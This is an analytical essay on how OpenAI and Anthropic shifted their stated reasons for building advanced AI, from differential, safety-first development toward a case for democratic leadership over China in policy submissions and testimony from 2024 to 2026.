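# How AI labs' stated reasons for building AI moved from safety-first development to democratic leadership over China, 2024 to 2026

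## Differential development and the labs' original case for building AI

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their leaders have long described the technology as a possible threat to humanity, so they have had to explain why they build it. Their early explanation was the safety-first case, which holds that a lab should build advanced AI because it will do so more carefully than others would and will keep safety work ahead of capabilities. From mid-2024, their essays and policy submissions relied increasingly on a national-security case, which holds that the United States and other democracies must build advanced AI first because a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Labs still make both kinds of argument. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by Sam Altman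 and Greg Brockman, two of its founders, calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and considers AI development from commercial, national and human perspectives.

Behind the safety-first case stands an older idea from philosophy, about the order in which inventions arrive.

### The order in which technologies arrive

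The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "differential technological development" in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, about dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He argued that if a technology is feasible and promises large profits, somebody will probably develop it, because no government can enforce a ban everywhere. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal with tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild. Bostrom argued that people can still influence how fast various technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore recommended "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of the others.

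In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg gives the example of ocean voyages and vaccines. Nothing forced people to begin long voyages before they had vaccines, and if the same inventions had come in the opposite order, the New World could have escaped its massive epidemics.

Bostrom took the idea up again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked how the timing of advanced AI relative to other technologies changes the risk. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) then recast it for people who fund and regulate research. They propose delaying or halting technologies that raise a particular risk and bringing forward those that lower it. A safety technology lowers the risk by modifying the dangerous technology, as carbon capture does with a coal plant. A defensive technology protects people from it, and a substitute makes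 it unnecessary. Research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, is a safety technology because it alters the model itself. The approach requires that people can foresee what a technology will do and can still influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible.

Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, is more doubtful that people can foresee which technologies will be protective. A shield against nuclear missiles looks purely defensive, yet many analysts in the 1980s thought it would tempt the country behind it to strike first. AI is particularly hard to classify. In 2002 Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because it could help with other dangers by advising on policy and by shortening the interval between the first nanotechnological weapons and the defences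 against them. Nielsen replies that if AI helps attackers more than defenders, it makes matters worse, and he suspects that few people now would count work on superintelligence as differential development. He also finds it plausible, and unsettling, that the world will need superintelligence to build its defences. A lab that builds dangerous technology therefore needs some reason to believe that it speeds up protective technology more.

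### Ordering technologies, ordering developers

All of these examples concern the order in which technologies should be developed. On this reading, AI safety should come before capability, no matter who develops them. For example, reliable ways to check whether a model is deceiving its users should exist before anyone has a model that deceives them well.

One can also want careful developers to reach advanced AI before careless ones. Bostrom moved from ordering technologies to ordering developers within a single paragraph. He wrote that advances that help attack and defence equally are neutral for security, unless they come from "countries we identify as responsible". In that case they are welcome to the extent that they increase "our technological superiority over our potential enemies".

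A careful company that rushes to stay ahead of a careless one can get the developers in the right order but the technologies in the wrong order, because rushing leaves less time for safety research. The two orders are compatible only if the leader uses its lead for safety, a premise that researchers have also examined with a formal model of racing. Ordering developers also requires someone to decide who is careful, and the definition doesn't specify who that is. In the labs' earliest texts, the careful party is a company or a research project. If it is "the democracies" instead, most of the national-security case follows without any new reasoning about safety.

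### Five questions, and OpenAI's Charter as a first case

Labs often use both orderings in one document, and they change the emphasis from one audience to the next. Five questions make their statements easier to compare:

1. What reason does the lab give for building fast, or first?
2. Is safety a goal, a limit or a means?
3. What is the lead for?
4. When would the lab slow down?
5. What does the lab ask government to do?

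A lab can treat safety as a goal it pursues for its own sake, a limit that can stop other work, or a means to something else, such as winning customers or a contest between states. In the later statements, a lead is the time by which one country's best models are ahead of another's, usually given in months, while in the early statements it is more often a company's position relative to other companies.

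OpenAI first published its Charter, a page of principles, in April 2018 (Willison, 2026), when it was still a non-profit research organisation with no product to sell. The Charter committed OpenAI to artificial general intelligence (AGI) that benefits everyone, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

OpenAI's reason for building AI was to influence how AGI affects society. It thought that advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough, and that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". It did not claim that it had to build AGI first, and would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build safe and beneficial AGI.

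Safety was both a goal for OpenAI and a limit on how it would compete. OpenAI promised to do the research that makes AGI safe and to promote the use of that research across the field. It also feared that the last stage of development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised, unusually, to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

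In OpenAI's original case for building AI, a lead mattered only because it would give the company influence over how the world uses AGI. OpenAI promised to use that influence for the benefit of all.

OpenAI's well-known promise to stop competing applied only if a safety-conscious rival was close to succeeding, not if OpenAI's own models turned out to be dangerous. OpenAI didn't name anyone outside the company to judge whether a rival was safety-conscious or how close it was, and said it would settle the specifics case by case. Two equally advanced labs, each convinced that it was the careful one, could both make this promise and keep racing.

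OpenAI asked nothing of government. It offered to cooperate with research and policy institutions and hoped for a global community that would address AGI's problems together. It named no country as a partner or a threat, so a Chinese project with the right values could in principle have triggered the promise.

Three terms describe what may have happened to this argument since. "Replaced" means that the China argument is now the only justification. "Extended" means that the lab defends a lead over China as a way to serve safety. "Abandoned" means that the lab has withdrawn a commitment that followed from the safety-first case. A lab can abandon a commitment while extending its argument, because abandonment concerns its promises rather than its reasons. An extended case differs from a replaced one in what the lab says the lead is for. If the lab says it would use the months it gains for specific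 safety work, or would accept a specific rule, safety is still part of the justification.

The Charter's promise is hard to classify under these terms. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, set out five principles for OpenAI and omitted the promise, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. Altman did write that he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". He was predicting joint restraint, whereas the Charter had promised unilateral restraint. Yet OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, and campaigners at Not For Private Gain listed the promise as surviving in their *November update*, which compared OpenAI's obligations before and after its corporate restructuring. By the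 strict definition, OpenAI has not abandoned the promise, because it has not withdrawn it. But the promise cannot restrain the company much if its chief executive no longer includes it among the company's principles.

### The safety-first case in early 2023

OpenAI next explained itself at length in February 2023, after it had released ChatGPT and while competitors were hurrying to respond. *Planning for AGI and beyond* said the company would act as if the risks of AGI were existential. It also said "it's important that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases", which is a concise statement of differential development.

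OpenAI's condition is more lenient than it sounds, because a lab can meet it while safety falls further behind capability. Suppose that, in invented units, capability advances by 10 in one year and safety by 1, and that the next year capability advances by 20 and safety by 3. The ratio of safety progress to capability progress rises from 0.10 to 0.15, but the yearly shortfall also grows, from 9 to 17. OpenAI also called treating safety and capability separately a false dichotomy, because its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. This argument has some merit, but it makes the ratio hard to measure, since the same work may count toward both.

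OpenAI went well beyond the Charter on slowing down. It thought that labs might eventually need independent review before training a new system, and that the most advanced labs might have to agree to limit the growth of compute (the computing power, mostly specialised chips, used to train and run models). It wanted public standards for when a lab should stop a training run. It expected that coordination among AGI efforts "to slow down at critical junctures" would be important, perhaps even where the technical problems did not require it, to give society time to adapt. It now also wanted governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale.

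One sentence in the essay anticipates the later argument for democratic leadership. OpenAI wrote that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world, and that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead could do that too". OpenAI did not name a regime or propose a policy in response, but it was treating an autocratic government's lead as a danger comparable to misalignment more than a year before the change of language in 2024.

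Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, published *Core views on AI safety* in March 2023. The company made it a key goal to "differentially accelerate" safety work, a phrase close to Bostrom's vocabulary. It gave four reasons why a company with that goal should train frontier models. First, the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Second, some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow a written set of principles. Third, researchers need to see how the behaviour of models and safety methods changes as models grow. Fourth, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will need large models to prove it.

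Anthropic admitted that this created a difficult trade-off. Safety research at the frontier might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers with models far behind everyone else's. Anthropic said it generally did not publish research that makes models more capable. It also said it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, deploying Claude only after the gap with the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond certain capability thresholds only if it could meet safety standards. It loosened those commitments in February 2026.

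Anthropic's view of when to slow down depends on how hard safety proves to be. If the problem is easy, current techniques are largely sufficient. If it is moderately hard, a large scientific effort can solve it, and Anthropic expected its research to matter most in this case. If it is essentially insoluble, nobody should develop very advanced AI, and Anthropic's task is to provide the evidence and warn others. If it is just short of insoluble, developers might need to concentrate on safety research while "halting AI progress in the meantime". Because signs of the bad cases may be sudden and hard to spot, Anthropic wrote that it should assume it might be in one of them until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. Taken literally, this rule is demanding for a company that continues to train larger models.

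In *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, Matuschak complained that it does not discuss incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to accelerate, or how Anthropic's conduct would affect other labs. The second omission is more damaging to a safety-first case, because a careful lab at the frontier may make the others move faster. In a later thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, critics accused Anthropic's leaders of letting early investors and staff believe that the company would release only second-best models, then releasing Claude 3 Opus and its successors without acknowledging a change of policy. The written text of March 2023 partly supports them. It records a past decision to hold a model back and a wish not to advance capabilities, but it contains no promise to stay in second place.

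### Altman in Beijing, Amodei in the Senate

The two companies' chief executives spoke about the international side of AI about six weeks apart in the summer of 2023, and the views they expressed differed from their later positions.

On 10 June Altman spoke by video to a conference in Beijing hosted by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit supported by China's science ministry and the city government. Sarah Zheng reported for Bloomberg, in *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*, that he told his listeners China had some of the best AI talent in the world and that alignment was hard enough to need "the best minds from around the world". According to *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent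 and argued that great powers had found ways to cooperate even in the most difficult times. ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking* lists Anthropic representatives among the conference's speakers.

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a US Senate subcommittee three reasons for developing AI despite risks he considered severe (Amodei 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). The first was that the benefits would be profound. The second was that if Americans gave the technology up, its power and its dangers would pass to "adversaries who do not share our values". The third was that the best remedies for the dangers of powerful AI often involve powerful AI, so work at the frontier helps a lab develop safety techniques and warn others. *Core views* makes the third argument too. In the second, Amodei ranked developers by country,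 although he did not say which countries he meant.

Neither speech is good evidence of a settled company position, because Altman was a guest of a Chinese institution and Amodei was asking American senators for legislation. Together with the two companies' essays, though, the speeches show that the labs could use both national rivalry and international cooperation as arguments in 2023. The labs later changed how much weight they gave each.

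### Why chips matter

Amodei's first recommendation to the senators was that the United States secure the AI supply chain, "in order to maintain its lead" and keep the technology from bad actors. He meant chipmaking machines, chips, and finished models, which thieves could "export" by copying them from a company's servers. He began with chips because, as he explained in the same testimony, the power of an AI system is roughly the number of chips used to train it, times their speed, times the effectiveness of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, that their speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient every year. Together, these estimates imply that the power of AI systems was growing roughly six- to twentyfold a year.

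Advanced chips are easier to restrict than algorithms, which spread as ideas and code, because chips are physical objects and the most advanced ones depend on very few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML has a de facto monopoly on advanced photolithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon with light, and Nielsen thinks a competitor might need well over a decade to match it. US export controls use this dependence by restricting the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Without the chips, Chinese labs have less compute for training, and without the equipment, Chinese factories struggle to make equivalents. In 2018, the United States pressed ASML to restrict its sales to China, and in October 2022 it imposed broad limits on China's access to advanced chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 reached much further, capping exports to roughly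 150 countries by the count in Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

Bostrom's pessimism about bans applies less to chips than to most technologies. He had in mind technologies that "do not rely on rare materials or large manufacturing plants", and chipmaking relies on very large plants. Sandberg, who reviewed historical attempts to restrict technology, finds that bans can work where the infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, but tend to fail where the technology is light and people badly want it. AI involves both kinds of technology, since a chip factory is hard to hide but an algorithm or a stolen model fits on a disk. Sandberg recalls that US controls on encryption largely failed in the 1990s because code was so easy to move. Export controls on chips can therefore raise the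 cost of frontier training in China without preventing it, and better algorithms can make up for some of the lost computing power.

### Slowing a rival and speeding oneself

Amodei asked for the supply-chain measures so that America would have "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies", without giving up its lead. He wanted a testing and auditing regime for new models, with checkpoints during training as well as before release. He told the senators that such standards could substantially slow AI development, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". This is already an extended case in the sense defined above, because it gives the lead a stated use, which is regulation at home.

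It is also an argument for slowing a rival rather than speeding up one's own work. Both lengthen a lead, and an argument for one can easily become an argument for the other, but they affect safety differently. Suppose an American lab is twelve months ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor. If export controls delay the competitor by six months, the American lab can spend six extra months on safety and still be twelve months ahead, and nobody reaches a dangerous capability any sooner. If the lab instead gains six months by working faster, it can also stop for six months and keep its old lead, but it only returns to its original schedule, having gained six months to study a more capable model.

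Those months are very useful if *Core views* is right that the important safety research needs frontier models. They add little if the research could proceed just as well on existing models, and they do harm if the lab gets there early and does not stop. So a case for going faster must assume that safety research is held back by a lack of early access to powerful models, and that the leader will really pause to use that access. A case for export controls needs neither assumption, and Amodei relied on neither when he testified to the Senate in July 2023. He asked senators to keep chips from adversaries, and he was also prepared for American companies to go more slowly.

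## OpenAI's case for "democratic AI", 2024 to 2025

Sam Altman wrote in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024 that the world had to choose between two kinds of AI. About a year earlier, he had told a Beijing audience that alignment needed the best minds from around the world. His article, "Who will control the future of AI?", described one future in which the United States and its allies develop AI and spread its benefits, and another in which authoritarian governments use it to cement and expand their power. "There is no third option," he wrote (quoted in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms*). Altman called the first kind "democratic AI". OpenAI's policy papers later used the label for AI that the United States and its partners build on democratic principles, as opposed to AI that China's government shapes.

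### Two futures

Altman thought the American lead in AI was fragile because authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake the United States. He cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner in AI would rule the world, and China's plan to lead by 2030. He predicted that if such governments got ahead, they would force companies to share user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens and build new cyberweapons. He concluded that the United States had to lead a coalition to keep the most advanced AI under the control of democracies.

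Altman made four requests, which Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) reproduced at length. He wanted stronger security at AI companies to stop hackers from stealing training data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He also wanted far more data centres and power plants. He asked for clear rules on export controls and foreign investment, including which chips and data could go into data centres abroad, and for new international institutions to set norms for AI.

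Safety comes up mainly in the request for institutions, which Altman had changed since Beijing. There he had cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Now he added a second model, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which the US government established in 1998 to standardise how people navigate the internet. ICANN coordinates names and addresses but has no inspectors, so it is a poor model for finding out whether somebody is training a dangerous system. Pablo Chavez, a former vice president for public policy at Google Cloud, noted that Altman also called for engagement with China to reduce catastrophic risk. Altman made that call within a plan to withhold technology from China.

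The claim that there is "no third option" is the weakest step in the argument. OpenAI's own essay of February 2023 had warned that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm, and an American lab could cause that harm even while winning the contest with China. The claim also leaves out partial cooperation between rivals, for which there was some basis at the time. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported growing evidence that Chinese scientists and officials were taking extreme AI risks seriously. The evidence came from research papers, public statements and government documents, including a Communist Party policy document of July 2024, the month of Altman's article. It doesn't prove that China would keep an agreement, but it suggests that a country can be both a competitor in AI and a possible partner on safety.

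The Center for AI Policy, a research group that worked on catastrophic risks, urged Congress in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* to debate how America could lead on AI safety. It called the issues too important to delegate to OpenAI.

### National security and the Economic Blueprint

OpenAI (2024) applied the argument to government work on 24 October, the day the White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security. Without naming China, it argued that democracies should continue to lead because AI can either strengthen or undermine democratic values.

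Safety was one of four values that OpenAI said would guide its national security work, along with democratic values, responsibility and accountability. It meant protecting people from harm, and OpenAI promised to review every proposed government project against it. OpenAI's usage policies at the time barred anyone from using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. These commitments limited what customers could do with OpenAI's technology but did not limit how fast OpenAI would develop more capable models, which had been the concern of the Charter and the 2023 essay.

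China became central to OpenAI's case in January 2025, when the company published its Economic Blueprint a week before Donald Trump returned to office. In the February edition, *AI in America* (2025), OpenAI called AI "a race America can and must win" and defined democratic AI by three principles. Markets should be free. Developers and users should be free to direct AI tools as they see fit, in exchange for following common-sense safety standards. And governments should not use AI to amass power, control their citizens or coerce other states. This definition covers how people and governments use AI and does not mention elections or courts, so a country without elections could in principle meet it.

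OpenAI compared AI regulation to early rules for cars. It blamed rules such as Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of each car with a flag, for stunting the British industry while America built roads and mass-produced cars. OpenAI accepted that AI needs rules of the road too, but added that developers and users are "the ones behind the wheel", which puts much of the responsibility for safety on the people who use a model. The analogy fits misuse well enough, but it does not cover a model that pursues goals nobody gave it, where the fault lies with the company that built it.

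The Blueprint also proposed that companies could volunteer to test their models with federal national security agencies, and in return would not have to follow state rules on the same risks. OpenAI soon developed this proposal further.

### The submission of March 2025

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited proposals for an AI Action Plan, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, replied on 13 March. Lehane (2025) opened with the president's order to sustain America's "global dominance" and warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, just as American labs approached AGI. OpenAI went beyond the appeal to national advantage that any company would have made in its reply. It tied nearly every request to China, including several it had commercial reasons to make anyway.

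The immediate trigger was R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January for anyone to download. Lehane judged it at best equal to several American models, but took it as proof that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He also argued that Beijing could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models and hand over user data. Both risks are serious for people who use DeepSeek's own service, but smaller for a company that runs the downloaded model on its own servers, because its data stays there and DeepSeek cannot alter the copy. DeepSeek could still have trained hidden behaviour into the model before releasing it.

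In a public summary of the submission, OpenAI (2025) now presented domestic regulation as a threat alongside China. It wrote that people need protection from both "autocratic powers" and "layers of laws and bureaucracy" that would keep them from benefiting from AI.

**State rules.** Lehane argued that states can enforce their AI laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so China gains whenever a state passes one. He counted 781 AI bills in the states that year. He proposed a voluntary partnership under the Commerce Department, perhaps through a "reimagined" US AI Safety Institute, the federal body for testing models. Companies that joined would share information about risks and capabilities, and in return would receive security intelligence, easier access to government contracts, protection from liability, and preemption, meaning federal law would override state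 law. His example of a state rule to override was SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models that the governor had vetoed in 2024. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that Congress would have to pass a law to make this possible.

The premise is partly true, but it does not justify a voluntary scheme, because a single set of binding federal rules would also solve the problem of fifty different sets of state rules. Lehane did not estimate how much any state law would slow an American lab. His count of bills overstates the problem, because most state AI bills have nothing to do with frontier models. *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025), for example, mentions overlapping bills on AI-powered discrimination in Texas and California. The preemption that Lehane spelled out concerned rules on "frontier model security", and OpenAI itself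 had called for public standards and independent review on that subject in 2023. The scheme does have one advantage, which is that a company would have to cooperate with federal testers to get the exemption, and federal law did not require even that.

**Exports.** China, Lehane wrote, would use its Belt and Road infrastructure programme to coerce poorer countries into adopting Chinese AI. America should therefore sell its own AI as widely as possible and keep it from China. He proposed to retain the three tiers of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule but to redraw them:

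- Tier I would take in allies and any country that commits to democratic AI principles and poses little risk of passing chips on. These countries would face no cap on computing power.
- Tier II would hold only countries with a history of letting American chips or designs reach China and its partners. They would face stricter security rules and could earn promotion.
- Tier III, meaning China and a few countries aligned with it, would get no access.

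By Meyer's count, the original rule let only 18 close allies import chips freely. Lehane also wanted the US government to coordinate global bans on Huawei chips and other infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party.

The argument for selling American AI more widely holds if countries that cannot buy it will buy Chinese AI instead. But every new customer is also a new route by which chips might reach China. Lehane proposed security conditions on foreign data centres to address this risk, and his whole proposal depends on how well governments enforce them. He measured success in sales terms, comparing the "total addressable market" (the world without China and its few allies) with the countries that would prefer American systems. The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule two months later, so nobody tried his version.

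**Infrastructure.** OpenAI wrote in the Blueprint that $175 billion in global funds was waiting for AI projects and would go to China-backed projects if America did not attract it. By March the figure was "hundreds of billions". Lehane concluded that the government should speed up permits, build transmission lines on the scale of the interstate highways, and support investment with tax credits, loans, purchase commitments and guarantees. His conclusion depends on the claim that money America fails to attract will go to China, but OpenAI offered no evidence for this. Investors could also put their money into Europe, the Gulf states or something other than AI. A better argument for the same policies, which doesn't depend on China, is that frontier models need a great deal of power and American transmission lines can take ten years or more to complete.

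Lehane wrote that American agencies should buy frontier models faster because China was making progress toward ambitious targets for using AI in its administration and military. Federal security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in commercial practice, and he saw no clear evidence that the extra time protected government data better. His complaint about procurement is reasonable, but China's targets are not evidence of which checks are safe to drop. OpenAI also stood to gain directly, since Lehane's possible criteria for a faster route included incorporation in the United States and having a model of the company's own in the top 20 of a recognised benchmark.

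### Would copyright law have ended the race?

Lehane made his strongest claim about China in the part of the submission on copyright. American developers train models on vast amounts of copyrighted text and argue that this is "fair use", a legal doctrine that permits some uses without the owner's consent. Authors, publishers and music labels were suing developers over the practice. Lehane called for a "freedom to learn" and wrote that if Chinese developers have unfettered access to data while American companies lack fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

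OpenAI's argument begins with the observation that Chinese developers will probably train on copyrighted work whatever American courts decide. If the courts rule against fair use, American labs will lose some data or have to pay for it, and Chinese labs will not. This would put American labs at a disadvantage, and the reasoning so far is sound. But to conclude that the United States would lose the race, OpenAI also needed to show that American labs could not replace what they had lost and that a country that falls behind cannot catch up, and it defended neither premise.

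One objection to the first is that labs could still buy licences, use public-domain works and train on government records, which Lehane wanted Washington to digitise in the same submission. Data was also only one of four keys to winning that OpenAI had named in the Blueprint, along with chips, energy and talent, and in March Lehane still supported strict controls on China's access to chips. If chips matter as much as those controls imply, a disadvantage in data alone is unlikely to settle the contest.

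The effect also looks smaller by OpenAI's own numbers. Lehane wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount. If a ruling against fair use did as much damage as halving a lab's resources, the lab would lose about three-tenths of what a tenfold increase adds, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3. He also wrote that the cost of using a given level of capability falls about tenfold every 12 months. If the cost of training fell as fast, the lab would make up its loss in about three and a half months. Losing nine-tenths of its resources would set it back by a year.

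This rough calculation may understate the harm, because a model may learn things from good books and journalism that extra computing power cannot provide. A few months would also matter if the American lead were only a few months long. But falling behind temporarily does not mean losing permanently. By OpenAI's account, DeepSeek, a Chinese company with restricted access to advanced chips, had just matched several American models, which is evidence against the second premise.

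Critics ridiculed the claim when it appeared. The argument is also too broad. Chinese labs escape many costs that American labs bear, so a lab could use the same reasoning to attack any wage law, tax or environmental rule. There may well be good grounds for treating training as fair use, but they depend on what models take from a work and how that affects its market, not on competition with China.

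### Altman's testimony in 2023 and 2025

In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for a new federal agency to license and audit AI models, particularly those with dangerous capabilities (Fortune, 2025). Under his proposal, the agency could withdraw a licence and make developers comply with safety standards. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he told the senators (Peter Wildeford, *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*).

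Altman returned on 8 May 2025 for a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) still gave OpenAI's mission as AGI that benefits all of humanity, and wrote that the future could be "almost unimaginably bright" if the country took steps to secure an American-led version of AI built on democratic values. A questioner asked how much it would hurt America's chances of winning the race to follow the European Union into a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. According to the machine transcript on Coconote, Altman answered: "I think that would be disastrous." He wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

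A licence is a form of prior approval that works by making developers wait. In 2023 Altman had accepted that delay for the most dangerous models, but now he said that good regulation must not make anyone wait. The question was a leading one, and he could say that licensing a few very powerful systems is far from heavy-handed approval of AI in general.

Altman took a similar position on standards. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the country needed a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to help develop AI standards. The executives of AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft said yes. Altman replied that he didn't think it was needed but that it could be helpful, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). The privacy professionals' association IAPP took him to mean that industry could work out the right standards and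 guardrails on its own. Altman was not alone in changing his tone. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, saw a notable shift among several industry leaders, who urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach.

### Democratic AI in a monarchy

The day before the hearing, OpenAI (2025) had launched OpenAI for Countries, which put the export argument into practice. It offered to help governments build data centres, provide their citizens with a customised ChatGPT and set up funds for local start-ups. Partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI aimed for ten projects in a first phase and would coordinate them with the US government. In Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), Lehane again described a choice the world would have to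 make between democratic and autocratic AI.

The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and described the programme as "rooted in democratic values". OpenAI was interested in the country before it began using democratic language. In February 2024, five months before the Washington Post article, Altman suggested that the UAE could serve as the world's "regulatory sandbox" for AI and later help lead the way to global rules, according to Newman's *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a ‘regulatory sandbox’ for AI* (2024).

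Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the partnership by arguing that working with non-democratic governments can help them become more liberal. "There's a bet that you make that engagement is better than containment," he said in WIRED's *'Sovereign AI' Has Become a New Front in the US-China Tech War*. Lehane defended it on strategic grounds, saying in Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) that he hoped the deal would lead as many countries as possible "onto the U.S. rails".

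Lehane's defence has some support among people who study the region. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the view that America's advantage in chips could draw the UAE and other "swing states" away from Chinese technology. Critics cited by Axios feared that American chips and know-how would reach China through the UAE, which had been close to China. Both sides are arguing about alliances. Even if Lehane's plan succeeds and the Emirates run on American AI, their citizens may have no more political freedom than before.

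Kwon did address democracy, but he made a prediction that only the Emirati government's later conduct can confirm. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations rejected the reasoning behind it in The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”*. She argued that a company serving a government that doesn't protect free expression helps consolidate control over people's rights. Kwon had also told a conference in Malaysia that OpenAI would provide "the engine" and partner countries "the steering", as Schwartz (2025) reported in *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*. In a monarchy, that may leave most decisions about the technology to the government.

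A project that became public in February 2026 raised harder questions about the label. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working on a ChatGPT for the UAE's government with G42, an Emirati company chaired by the president's brother and national security adviser. It might carry content restrictions, and one person who worked on it said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. The public would keep the global version, which OpenAI planned to adapt to Emirati law while telling users when a restriction applied. OpenAI responds to such worries with the "red-line principles" in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. These principles put human safety and human rights first, and OpenAI applies them to every deployment, including those under OpenAI for Countries.

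Telling users about a restriction is better than hiding it. But a chatbot that follows a ruling family's line would still be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's definition of democratic AI, which includes people's freedom to direct AI and bars governments from using it to amass control. The word "democratic" fits more easily if it refers to where the technology comes from. Even then, Tech Policy Press reported that some people doubt the United States can be the home of democratic AI while its own democracy is in trouble.

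Safety had a practical role in this programme. In an addendum on security, OpenAI listed three guiding principles, the first of which was to "extend and maintain our technology leadership". It also promised to evaluate risks before each new deployment, because some advanced models might be too dangerous for some locations under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. This allowed OpenAI to keep a model out of a particular data centre, but the addendum did not promise to delay building a model.

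### From chips to electricity

From June 2025, OpenAI's argument about China was largely about electricity supply. OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), published that month, noted that China had approved ten new nuclear reactors the year before, with ten more coming online that year. It proposed an "American AI Leadership Reserve", modelled on the US petroleum reserve, in which long-term contracts for computing power would reassure investors in data centres and power plants. It also proposed trusts that would give communities near the data centres a share of the profits, much as Alaska shares its oil revenue. It mentioned safety only in passing.

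In September, OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) reported that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, equal to about a third of total US capacity. The company built its autumn campaign on this figure. On 27 October, Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House again, compared the Chinese figure with the 51 gigawatts added in the United States, and called the difference an "electron gap". He asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year, supported by tax credits, faster permits, a reserve of raw materials and more trained electricians.

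The electricity argument has the firmest premise of OpenAI's arguments about China, because its figures are specific and data centres need power. But the target would not close the gap. If China kept adding 429 gigawatts a year and America went from adding 51 to adding 100, the yearly difference would fall from 378 gigawatts to 329. Lehane also cited domestic demand and the retirement of old plants, which explain the target better than competition with China does. Extra electricity also does not give China the advanced chips it lacks, so comparing power plants overstates how close the two countries are in computing power.

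Near the end of the letter, Lehane made requests that would directly help safety research. He wanted clearer permission under export rules for tests of whether models can help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and legal immunity for companies that check, under strict controls, whether their models can produce child abuse material. Fear of prosecution can discourage such tests. He also asked for more staff for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the AI Safety Institute was now called. He repeated the March proposal that companies working with CAISI should get relief from state laws on the security and safety of frontier models.

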